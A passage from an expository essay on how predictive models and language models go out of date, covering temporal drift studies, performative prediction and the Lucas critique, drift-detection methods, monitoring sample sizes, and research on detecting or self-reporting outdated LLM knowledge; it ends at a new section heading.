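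Thomas and colleagues trained models on web text either from all years up to a cutoff or from only the last five years, and compared their predictions for the following year. The recent text usually gave better results on general web pages and medical abstracts, but not on scientific papers from arXiv. The benefit of recent data was clearer for labelled examples. They trained a model to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities using a fixed number of examples, and its accuracy in the next year was 2.6 points higher on average when all the examples came from the latest year instead of from all earlier years.

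That experiment fits a team that has to pay experts for every new label. A team that already has old labels must decide whether to use them alongside the new ones or discard them. Thomas and colleagues suggest sampling old data less often as it ages rather than discarding it.

### Tasks on which models hold up

Some models barely get worse with time. Of the eight tasks Luu and colleagues studied, only the Yelp task showed no clear relation between a model's score and the time separating its training data from its test data. A model trained on reviews from the earliest period scored 58.6 on reviews from 2014 and 58.3 on those from 2019.

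In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2022), Oshin Agarwal and Ani Nenkova tested whether models built on pretrained language models perform worse as time passes. They chose tasks in which the correct answer doesn't depend on the date, such as finding the names in a sentence. On some of these tasks, an unchanged model's scores did not fall over time, but training on more recent data improved the results on every task.

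Both findings can be true. A model's score can stay at 80 even though a new model would reach 85 on the same data, perhaps because the data have become easier. The old model has then aged by 5 points under the definition used here, but a user who watches only its score won't notice. A hospital that needs a minimum level of accuracy can keep the old model, but a trader whose competitors have the new one may not be able to.

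Models can also score higher on later data. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two OpenAI models from 2026, did better on questions about later news in a collection that runs from 2007 to 2020, but worse on later scientific papers in a citation-matching task. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models were better at recognizing later fake Reddit posts in a set from 2012 to 2019, all written before the models' training cutoff. Because scores can rise as well as fall on later data, the lower scores on later scientific papers do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had become outdated.

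Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that researchers have often mistaken harder data for a model's failure to keep up. They divide the old model's accuracy on a later period by that of a model trained on that period, whereas others subtract one from the other. Holzinger and Colletti used one of the same datasets, a collection of yearbook portraits, but their measure of decay doesn't correct for harder data. On these portraits, one model's accuracy around 1970 fell from 99% on the current year to 77% on the years that followed. But it was still about 90% as accurate as models trained on those later years, which implies that those models averaged only about 86%. By subtraction, about 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder pictures and 9 from the model's age.

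The ratio makes the old model look somewhat better than it was. The new models beat guessing, which is right about half the time, by 36 percentage points, and the old one beat it by 27, three quarters as much. Iovine and colleagues also cap the ratio at 100%, which hides cases where an old model beats a new one. The correction still matters. From 1930 to 2013, the methods they tested kept between 96% and 98% of the achievable accuracy on average, so most of these classifiers lost accuracy slowly, with a few bad periods.

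How researchers build a test can affect the measured decline as much as the model does. According to Thomas and colleagues, Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie show in *Temporal leakage in LLM backtesting* (2026) that the fall in scores after a training cutoff depends on how the benchmark is built. For example, in the test on German statutes, Prior and colleagues accepted only questions whose answers an amendment had changed, because they wanted to study that kind of failure. A random sample of legal questions from the same months would have covered mostly unchanged law, and the same two models would have looked far less out of date.

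## When using a model changes the world it describes

So far, the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the model. Nobody moved the bridge because of the 1935 map. But people act on models, and their actions can change the data that the model describes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and give the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default:

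1. The bank fits a model to its records of past loans.
2. It uses the model to set interest rates, and charges more to applicants with a high predicted risk.
3. The higher payments push some of these borrowers into default.
4. The new records show more defaults among them than the model predicted.

The model was right about past borrowers but became wrong because the bank used it. Its forecast partly fulfils itself. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) mentions traffic forecasts as an example of the opposite, forecasts that defeat themselves. Drivers who hear that a route is clear may all take it and jam it.

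A recession would also raise defaults, and the bank could not tell from its records alone which had caused the increase. To find out, it could keep charging the old rate to a few randomly chosen applicants. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of a group will default. If 16% of those who pay the new rate default, but only 12% of those who pay the old one, the bank can attribute two percentage points of the error to the economy and the other four to its use of the model.

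The loop also violates the data processing inequality's assumption that the model has no influence on the later world. Suppose a mapmaker draws a footpath that doesn't exist, and walkers who trust the map wear one into the grass. The map now contains information about the present landscape that nobody could have found in the old landscape.

### Inflation, unemployment and the Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that wages in Britain had risen faster in years of low unemployment. Economists built similar relations into their forecasting models, and some concluded that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the relation depended on the policy in force and could stop holding when a government tried to exploit it.

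His explanation starts with sellers who know the price of their own product but not the general price level. A baker who sees the price of bread rise by 5% can't tell whether people want more bread or whether all prices have risen. She has a reason to bake more only in the first case. She therefore compares the rise with the inflation she expected, treats part of the difference as extra demand for bread, and bakes a little more. Across the whole economy, this gives

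output = trend + b × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation varies around an average of 2%, which everyone expects. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend and more people have jobs. An economist who extends this line would predict that a constant 6% inflation keeps output 2% above trend. But once sellers expect 6%, output returns to trend, and the government has higher inflation with no gain in jobs.

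Policy also affects the slope. In Lucas's model, b is proportional to

L / (L + G),

where L is the variance of price changes that affect only one market and G is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If L and G are equal, this fraction is 1/2. If an erratic policy makes G four times as large, the fraction falls to 1/5, because sellers learn that most price rises have nothing to do with their own product. The rule linking inflation to output has then changed, which makes this a concept shift.

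Lucas accepted that the models of his time made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters often refitted their equations, and when recent forecasts had all been too high or all too low, they adjusted the next one to compensate. These corrections work while a relation drifts slowly, but they do not show what would happen under an untried policy.

The error from ignoring expectations can be large. Lucas calculated that a tax credit for buying equipment would increase investment about seven times as much if firms expected frequent but brief credits as if they believed the credit was permanent, because they would hurry to buy before it ended. With credits that lasted a year on average and returned after about five, the effect was 4.5 times as large. These figures assume that firms adjust within a year, and Lucas expected slower adjustment to reduce them somewhat. He concluded that economists could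 predict a policy's effects only if the policy followed a rule people understood, and only after estimating how behaviour varied with the rule.

### Why the breaks are hard to find

The main objection to the Lucas critique is that economists have seldom found such breaks in real data. They usually test for one by checking whether a relation, such as the demand for money in Britain, keeps the same coefficients when the policy behind it changes. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence confirming the critique, and numerous studies that they regard as refuting it for particular relations.

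Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, replied that this test can easily miss a real break. When he applied it to a model economy, it could not detect the critique's relevance in small samples. Suppose the slope b falls from 0.5 to 0.2 because the standard deviation of inflation has risen from 1 point to 2. Other influences on output have a standard deviation of 2%, and an economist has ten years of quarterly data from before the change and ten from after it. By a rough calculation, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the change only about 14% of the time.

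Longer records cover larger changes in policy. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, used British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable shifts in wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts came when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates began to break down in the late 1960s. However, the First World War also began in 1914 and changed labour markets in many other ways.

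In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard studied the United States after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed its policy to bring inflation down. He found that the change had little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. This may be because bond traders revise their expectations every day, while many wage contracts last for years.

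Lindé's result weakens the studies that found no break, but it doesn't show that one occurred. The evidence as a whole supports Lucas's warning that a relation can break under a new policy, but it gives much less support to the idea that every policy change soon causes a large break.

### Stock-market predictors after publication

Finance offers a better test, because researchers have published many models of stock returns, each on a known date. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or recent share-price gains, that earlier research had linked to later returns. For each characteristic, they simulated a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and bets against the fifth with the lowest. They then compared the portfolio's returns in three periods.

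| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 27 years | 0.58% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 5 years | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 13 years | 0.26% | 58% |

The estimated falls differ slightly from the falls in the simple averages because they come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns.

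The middle period, after the sample ends but before publication, separates the effect of luck from the effect of publication. If a researcher tries many characteristics and publishes the most successful one, the result is probably partly luck, which should end with the sample whether or not anyone reads the paper. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at most 26% of the original return to statistical bias. The true share may be lower because some investors may have learned of the finding before publication and started trading on it. The fall after publication is 32 percentage points larger, which they treat as a minimum estimate of the effect of investors trading on the published finding.

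If luck alone explained the 26% decline, returns should have fallen as soon as the sample ended, but average returns in the first year afterwards were about the same as before. Early trading or outside changes may therefore account for part of the decline, although McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for single years are imprecise.

Returns might also have fallen because trading became cheaper for everyone. But when McLean and Pontiff removed changes common to all the predictors in a given month, the fall after publication was still 53%. After publication, investors also traded the stocks involved more, and short selling of stocks with low predicted returns increased relative to short selling of those with high predicted returns. Each predictor's returns began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, as one would expect if the same investors were using them all.

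*Why and how systematic strategies decay* puts more weight on statistical bias. It reports that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much the predictors' risk-adjusted performance declined. Both explanations fit this result, since later predictors could have attracted more traders or come from a longer search through the same data. The other important variables, however, are directly related to overfitting. Luck is therefore a likely reason why some predictors fade more than others, but publication may still reduce performance on average.

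The published predictors kept some of their value. McLean and Pontiff found that the remaining returns were higher for predictors involving stocks that are risky or expensive to trade. Traders have little reason to exploit a pattern once the expected profit no longer covers their costs, so the pattern can survive in a weaker form.

### Retraining in a feedback loop

An investor or a bank whose model predicts less well than it did can fit a new one to recent data. But people may respond to the new model too, and change the data again. Perdomo and colleagues ask when this process settles. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone uses a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if no other parameters have a lower average loss on D(θ). Retraining on data from D(θ) then returns the same model.

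They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which is large if the loss rises steeply on either side of the best parameters. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a forecast of one number, scored by its squared error, γ and β are equal, so this bound guarantees that retraining approaches the stable model if the data move by less than one unit for each unit of change in the forecast.

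Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a road. Without a forecast, the delay is 30 minutes. Each minute of forecast delay leads enough drivers to avoid the road that the actual delay falls by b minutes. The first model forecasts 30 minutes, and each later model forecasts the delay that followed the previous forecast.

| Round of retraining | Forecast if b = 0.5 (minutes) | Forecast if b = 1.2 (minutes) |
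|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 30 |

Suppose a road has a 30-minute delay when no delay is forecast, and each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the actual delay by b minutes. If b is 0.5, repeated retraining settles the forecast at 20 minutes, which is correct because 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. If b is 1.2, a forecast of 13.6 minutes would also be correct, but retraining never reaches it. A forecast of 30 minutes empties the road, so the next model forecasts no delay, the drivers all return, and the delay is 30 minutes again.

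Convergence can be slow even when the condition holds. Removing 99% of the initial error takes seven rounds with a feedback of 0.5, 44 with 0.9 and 459 with 0.99. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that engineers stop retraining when the updates become small. Small updates can mislead them if the forecast strongly reinforces itself. With a positive feedback of 0.99, an update of 0.1 minutes means that the forecast is still about 10 minutes from its stable value. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) adds that the strength of the feedback determines whether a forecaster can give valid margins of error.

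A stable model need not have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues consider a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and this frequency rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a smaller average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy increases it. A company that judges its model only by its error could therefore benefit from making its customers more predictable.

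Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model is close to the one with the smallest error if the data distribution changes little in response to changes in the model and the loss is strongly convex. Neither model is necessarily good for the people whose outcomes it predicts. For example, the bank's model could correctly predict defaults caused by the interest rates the bank sets using those predictions.

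### When the feedback is strong

Hardt studies outcomes that depend heavily on the forecast but also have a part that does not, which he calls a stable signal. For example, a video platform shows a video more prominently when it forecasts a longer watch time. Suppose the watch time is 1.2 times the forecast plus 6 minutes that reflect the video's quality. If each new forecast equals the previous watch time, forecasts that start at 6 minutes rise to 13.2, 21.8 and 32.2, and keep growing.

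An engineer can stop this growth by adding a penalty for large forecasts, a technique called regularization. With a penalty of weight δ, the next forecast is

(6 + 1.2 × current forecast) / (1 + δ).

Hardt proves that this process settles if the feedback is smaller than 1 + δ. With δ at 1, the forecast settles at 7.5 minutes, half the 15 minutes that people then spend watching the video. The forecast for a video of twice the quality settles at twice the value, so the platform still ranks the two correctly.

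This ranking is reliable only if the feedback is about equally strong for all videos. A better video with a quality of 7 minutes and a feedback of 0.5 would settle at 4.7 minutes, below the worse one.

Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining. In the navigation example with b at 0.5, the first three forecasts are 30, 15 and 22.5 minutes. The second change is −0.5 times the first, so the engineer can estimate the feedback as −0.5 and calculate the stable forecast of 20 minutes. The method fails if the world is also drifting for other reasons. If roadworks add 3 minutes to the delay before the third forecast, that forecast becomes 25.5 minutes, and the engineer would wrongly estimate the feedback as −0.7.

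Other problems have no stable forecast, especially when people act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. It cites data from Wisconsin in which the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off.

In an extreme version, every pupil with a forecast of 50% or less gets help and graduates, and every other pupil gets no help and fails. Any forecast is therefore wrong. If the school retrains only on the latest year, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 100%. If it retrains on all years so far, they are 0, 100, 50, 67, 50, 60 and 50%, and gradually approach 50%.

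Farina and Perdomo study learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They prove that picking at random among the successive models such a method produces gives a nearly stable mixture, however people respond to the forecasts. Finding a single stable model, by contrast, can be impossible, or so hard that no known method does it efficiently in general.

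Stability guarantees little here, since a forecast near 50% does not help the school identify who will graduate. Fitting the model to all past years works in this example only because the school's own forecasts caused the swings. If outside changes had caused them, old records would bias the model toward conditions that no longer exist.

The feedback is most direct when a model's own output replaces the data it learns from, which can lead to what researchers call model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that language models degraded when each generation learned from text written by the previous one. Rare words and facts disappeared first, and by the ninth generation a prompt about church towers produced nonsense about jackrabbits. Sampling explains part of the loss. A word that makes up one in a thousand words has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of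 1,000. If the word is absent, a model that only counts words in that sample can never produce it. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse when generated text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it. In Hardt's terms, the human text provides a stable signal. Web collections now contain more machine-written text, but developers who keep the older human text are closer to the conditions under which models avoided collapse.

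## How the user of a model can tell that it is out of date

Most of what a user knows about a model's quality dates from when its developer built it. A good fit to the training data shows that the model describes the distribution that data came from. A held-out test, which scores the model on data set aside before training, shows that the model didn't just memorize its examples, but the test data come from the same period as the training data. A weather model is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance of rain, but if the developer checked this on old data, the result holds only for the period that data covers. The model's confidence in an answer is no better as evidence of its current quality, because it depends only on the input and on weights fixed during training.

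Checks that track a model's inputs, predictions and confidence, or that count outcomes separately, can miss a complete failure. For example, a model receives an input x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and predicts an outcome y. During training y always equalled x, so the model learned that rule and makes every prediction with 100% confidence. Then the rule flips to y = 1 − x. The inputs, predictions and outcomes are each still half zeros and half ones, and the model's confidence is still 100%, but its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 0%. A user could not detect the change from any number of new inputs or from a separate count of new outcomes, but could detect it from a single input paired with its outcome.

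Real rules seldom reverse so completely, and when a rule changes, the inputs often change somewhat too. But the user can't count on finding a change in the inputs.

### What new inputs alone cannot show

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what a modeller must assume if she has old examples with outcomes but only inputs from the new setting. They considered three assumptions:

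1. The old and new inputs are similar.
2. At least one of the rules she could choose has a low error in both settings.
3. Every input keeps its old probability of each outcome, so the only change is covariate shift.

The first two assumptions together are enough, because of the upper limit on the new error described earlier. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if either of them is missing, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed under the other two assumptions.

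The third assumption guarantees little, though it sounds strong. Suppose the older houses in a street have even numbers and the newer ones, across the road, have odd numbers. An insurer knows which of the older houses flood and considers only rules of the form "every house beyond number n floods". The older houses beyond number 50 flood, so the insurer sets n to 50. The third assumption holds because no house is in both groups, so none can have changed its outcome. The inputs are also similar, because both rows run the whole length of the street. But if the ground on the odd side slopes the other way, the houses below number 50 flood there, and the insurer's rule is wrong about every newer house.

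If the first assumption fails, the new inputs may lie where there are no old data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no adjustment of the inputs can create outcomes there. Two worlds can agree on all the old data and give opposite outcomes for the new inputs, so any model has an error of 50% or more on those inputs in at least one of the two worlds.

A popular remedy is to give more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new inputs. Ben David and colleagues show that this can greatly improve the result in one task and greatly worsen it in another, although the modeller sees identical data in both. Suppose the insurer has to make the same prediction for all the newer houses. Of the older houses, 60% stand at the west end and stay dry, while 40% stand at the east end and flood. Of the newer ones, 90% stand at the east end. The insurer predicts "dry" without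 reweighting and "floods" with it. If the newer houses also flood at the east end and stay dry at the west end, reweighting cuts the error from 90% to 10%. If they flood at the west end and stay dry at the east end, it raises the error from 10% to 90%.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists four more impossibility results, published between 2012 and 2019, for learners without new outcomes. Most of the error limits in the survey also contain a term that, like λ in the limit described earlier, nobody can estimate.

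*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a more recent approach called testable learning. The learner receives old examples with outcomes and new inputs without them, and must either produce a model with a low error or reject the new sample. This protects against unfamiliar inputs but not against the flip, because the new inputs after the flip look exactly like the old ones. Any learner that accepts a sample when nothing has changed will therefore accept this one too.

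### Hume's problem and a model's track record

A model's years of success suggest that it is probably right today only if the present resembles the past, which is what a user without new outcomes wants to know. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, explains Hume's argument with bread, which has nourished people so far and which they expect to nourish them next time. This expectation assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone can't prove that assumption, since, in Hume's words, "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience can't prove it either, because any argument from experience already assumes it. Forecasting a model's next score from its earlier ones, as Thomas and colleagues did, depends on the same assumption.

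The flip also resembles a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. He called an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed before that time is both green and grue, so the same reasoning predicts both that emeralds first observed later will be green and that they will be blue. Likewise, the rule "y = x" and the rule "y = x until training ends, then 1 − x" fit the training data equally well.

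Under drift, a user cannot judge a model by its number of past successes alone, because the order of the observations also matters. Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that, if all success rates are equally likely at the start, someone who has seen n successes in N trials should expect another with probability (n + 1)/(N + 2). By this formula, a model that has passed 100 checks out of 100 has a 99% chance of being right next time. But calculations of this kind assume that the order of the observations makes no difference, which Henderson describes as a natural formal version of Hume's principle. If there is a 1% chance each day that the pattern the model was fitted to changes for good, the probability that it still holds 100 days after the last check is only 37%, however many checks the model passed before that.

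One argument for induction is that it has worked so far and so, by induction, will go on working. Some philosophers accept that this argument is circular but deny that this makes it worthless. However, someone who always expects the opposite of past experience can argue the same way, since his method has usually failed and so, by his own rule, will now succeed. David Papineau replies that the argument is only a consistency check for people who already reason inductively. P. F. Strawson thought that asking whether induction in general is justified was like asking whether a country's legal system as a whole is legal. Even if they are right, this doesn't help a user tell an outdated model from a current one, because both have worked in the past.

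John Norton and Samir Okasha give a more useful reply, arguing that each inductive inference depends on particular facts rather than on one general principle. Having been under 40 on every birthday so far is no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. On this view, the user should ask which facts his model depends on and whether they still hold. The 1935 map depends on nobody having moved the bridge, and a visitor can ask a resident about that before setting out. The resident's answer is reliable only if other facts hold, so the chain of justifications may never end. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a serious problem, but asking about the bridge is much easier than proving that nature is uniform.

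Hans Reichenbach and, more recently, Gerhard Schurz argued that induction is the best bet available, and gave up trying to prove that it will succeed. In Schurz's version, a forecaster compares methods by their track records and relies more on the ones that have done well. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, divides the argument into two steps. The first is meant to prove that this way of choosing is optimal, and the second that it selects ordinary induction in our world. Bakshi raises two problems for the second step.

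A user can apply Schurz's idea without settling that dispute, by scoring the model alongside a newly trained rival and a base-rate forecast and switching when either does better. The scoring requires a steady supply of outcomes. None of the replies to Hume justifies relying on a model if nobody scores it on new cases or checks the facts it depends on.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Inputs usually arrive long before outcomes, so many teams monitor inputs first. A common method compares recent data with the training data one feature at a time. If 40% of the patients in the training data were under 50 but only 25% of recent patients are, the gap at age 50 is 15 percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the age where this gap is largest. With 500 patients in each sample, the largest gap would exceed about 8.6 points by chance only 5% of the time, so a gap of 15 points would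 raise an alarm.

Many of these alarms do not mean that the model has become less accurate. A team that tests 100 independent features every week at the 5% level can expect five false alarms a week even if nothing has changed. With a million cases in each period, a rise in the share of women from 50% to 50.2% is statistically significant, but it would hardly affect most models. A model may stay accurate even when the drift is noticeable, as Vela and colleagues found. The method also misses changes that do not affect the inputs, such as the flip.

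An input alarm is therefore most useful as a reason to collect outcomes. The jump in sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020, for example, was a good reason to check a sample of them.

### Watching the errors

A team that learns the outcomes can monitor the model's errors directly. One of the simplest ways is the Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004. It rests on the idea that the error rate of a model in an unchanging world should settle down or fall, so a significant rise suggests a change. After the first 30 or so cases, it works as follows:

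1. After each new case, calculate the error rate p over all i cases so far, and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Record the values of p and s at the point where their sum was lowest, and call them p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s rises to p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start storing the new cases.
4. If p + s rises to p_min + 3s_min, declare a change, train a new model on the stored cases and start counting again.

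If p + s falls back below the warning level before reaching the second threshold, the program treats the warning as a false alarm and discards the stored cases.

Suppose p + s is at its lowest when a model has made 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Then p_min is 5% and s_min is 0.69%, so the warning comes when p + s reaches 6.4% and the alarm when it reaches 7.1%. If the true error rate jumps to 15% and errors arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after about 72 more cases and the alarm after about 157. The new model then has the roughly 85 cases between the warning and the alarm to learn from, which may be too few for anything complicated.

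A long record of success makes this method slower. If the model had made 500 errors in 10,000 cases before the same jump, the alarm would take about 450 cases, because the new errors would have to raise an average over a much longer history. ADWIN, a method Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà proposed in 2007, deals with this by changing how much history it keeps. It stores recent results in a window and compares the older and newer parts at many possible dividing points. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. Otherwise, the window keeps growing.

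### How many outcomes it takes

A team can test whether a model's accuracy has fallen below its former 95% by checking a random sample of recent cases and applying a one-sided test. The table gives the sample size needed to detect the fall 80% of the time, using the standard normal approximation.

| Accuracy now | Chance of a false alarm per test | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 44 |
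| 85% | 0.1% | 95 |
| 90% | 5% | 150 |
| 94% | 5% | about 3,100 |

The approximation slightly underestimates how many cases are needed when the sample is small. An exact calculation for the first row gives 52 cases, with an alarm if the model gets six or more wrong.

The first two rows show the trade-off between false alarms and delay. A team that tests a fresh sample every week at the 5% level will get two or three false alarms a year from a model that hasn't changed. At the 0.1% level it will get about one every 19 years, but each test needs more than twice as many cases. The better choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If somebody just looks at the data, a few false alarms do little harm. If the system automatically replaces the model with one trained on a small sample, each false alarm may leave the team with a worse model.

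Collecting even 44 cases can take a long time. A clinic that checks two outcomes a day needs 22 days. If each outcome takes 90 days to become known, the clinic has to wait almost four months after the change. A bank that wants to know whether borrowers default within a year needs at least a year to complete the test.

A decline in a model's accuracy takes longest to detect on rare cases. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a test that used to detect 95% of people with a disease now detects only 85%. The clinic needs 44 people who have the disease. If 1% of patients have it, the clinic must find out the true condition of about 4,400 patients, which takes 220 days at 20 patients a day. Checking only the patients whom the test flags would be less work, but it would never reveal the patients with the disease whom it misses.

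Users never observe some outcomes because of how they use the model. If a bank rejects everyone with a high predicted risk, it can't observe whether they would have repaid. The borrowers it accepts may still repay as expected even though the model has started to reject many applicants who would have repaid. The bank can detect this by lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise reject. This costs money, as does any other way of getting the missing outcomes.

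### Can a language model's internal state reveal outdated facts?

Labelling outcomes is expensive, so researchers have looked for signs of outdated knowledge inside language models. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) used dated records from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to identify facts that had changed after a model's training cutoff, such as who heads a country's government. They wrote 3,511 questions and put them to six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

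For each model, the researchers trained a linear probe, which scores how likely a fact is to have changed. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers the network computes while processing a question about the fact, with the weights fitted in training. They tested the probe on facts it hadn't seen. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, it gave the changed fact a higher score 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The paper's detailed tables put the range slightly higher, at 83% to 95%. Earlier methods, which look for signs of uncertainty, inconsistency or error, were right 49% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

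Outdated answers are hard to spot from a model's confidence. A filter that rejected only the most uncertain answers let 55% of the outdated ones through, and the models gave 31% of them with more confidence than a typical correct answer. Confidence still helps somewhat, because the models were more confident on average in correct answers than in outdated ones. The earlier methods probably scored so badly because the models also invented many answers about facts that had not changed. Uncertainty may separate correct answers from invented ones without showing which facts have changed.

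The data processing inequality limits what any such probe can detect. A model trained only on data from 2022 or earlier can't contain more information about an election in 2024 than the world of 2022 did. The probe can therefore detect how likely a fact was to change, for instance because a prime minister's term was about to end, but not whether it did. It could also detect traces of text written after the official cutoff, if any got into the training data.

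Elbadry and colleagues tried to show that the probe detects each model's own knowledge and doesn't just respond to the wording of the question. They gave two models identical questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The older model's probe gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. The two probes could therefore score the same question differently because they had learned different dates, even if the models held the same information.

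The models made little use of the signal in their answers. When the researchers removed it from one of the models, none of 300 answers changed. Amplifying it made the outdated name less likely in all five models they tried and did not make the current name less likely in any of them.

These results cover only small models and four kinds of fact, each with a single correct answer at any time. Changes in scientific opinion or social norms would be harder to label. Training the probe also requires examples of facts that have changed, so someone must already have up-to-date records. Users could then apply the probe to facts nobody has checked, but it is itself a model fitted to past changes and may also go out of date.

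### Asking a language model what it knows

An easier approach is to ask the model whether it has information about a given period. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including monthly inflation, share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The motivation was backtesting, in which an analyst asks a model to "predict" past events. A backtest is meaningless if the model has already learned what happened.

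Each fact had four multiple-choice questions. The first asked for the value and gave three or four options. The second asked the model to recall the value, and the third asked it to predict the value. Both listed every value twice, with a statement either that the model knew it or that it was guessing. The fourth was the same as the third, but told the model to answer as if it were the end of the previous month.

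A model can do well on such questions without knowing anything about the month in question. Repeating the previous month's value gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, and the Federal Reserve leaves its rate unchanged in 78% of months. The researchers therefore measured accuracy only on numerical facts for which the previous month's value is wrong, and gave rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. On the remaining 1,340 facts, guessing gives an accuracy of about 27%.

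| Model | Correct answers | Facts it claims to know | Correct on earlier facts it disclaims | Later facts it disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 53% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 37% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 31% | 78% |

"Earlier" and "later" refer to the point where each model's measured knowledge ends. The researchers placed that point where accuracy falls below the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance. The claims in the third column cover all 2,226 facts, so they aren't strictly comparable with the accuracy in the second.

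Qian and colleagues conclude that analysts can't validate a backtest by relying on what a model says it knows. GPT-5 was right about three quarters of the earlier facts it said it didn't know, so an analyst who kept only those facts would still be testing its memory. Telling it to answer as of a past date cut its claims to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Some of the apparent contradiction may come from the answer options, since a person who is 70% sure of a share price might reasonably choose "I do not know".

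The last column matters more to a user worried about outdated knowledge. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of every fact from after its knowledge ended, and two of the other models did so for nearly all such facts. Llama-3.3-70B was less reliable. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Its developer states a cutoff of December 2023. Two smaller models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, claimed knowledge of about 70% of the facts but got only 36% to 37% right.

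The measured end dates depend on the chosen thresholds. With a more lenient threshold, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six. The test used one country's financial data and one response per question, and all four large models date from 2024 or 2025. Its questions covered only past values, which never change. A model that correctly disclaims knowledge of 2025 may still name a chief executive who resigned that year if the question doesn't mention a date.

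*LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that models often have several partial cutoffs, which correspond to different phases of training, so a single cutoff date isn't enough to tell a user where a model's knowledge ends. Qian and colleagues advise analysts to measure where it ends, using dated facts from their own field, and to leave a margin for error. A lawyer could test the model on a list of amendments and the dates they took effect, and would then know from which date to check its answers against the current text of the law.

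## How fast a model must learn to keep up

When a model is out of date, its user can fit a new one but must decide how much of the old data to use. The latest observations match current conditions best, but a small sample can mislead by chance. Adding older observations reduces the effect of chance, but they describe conditions that have since changed.

### The best number of observations

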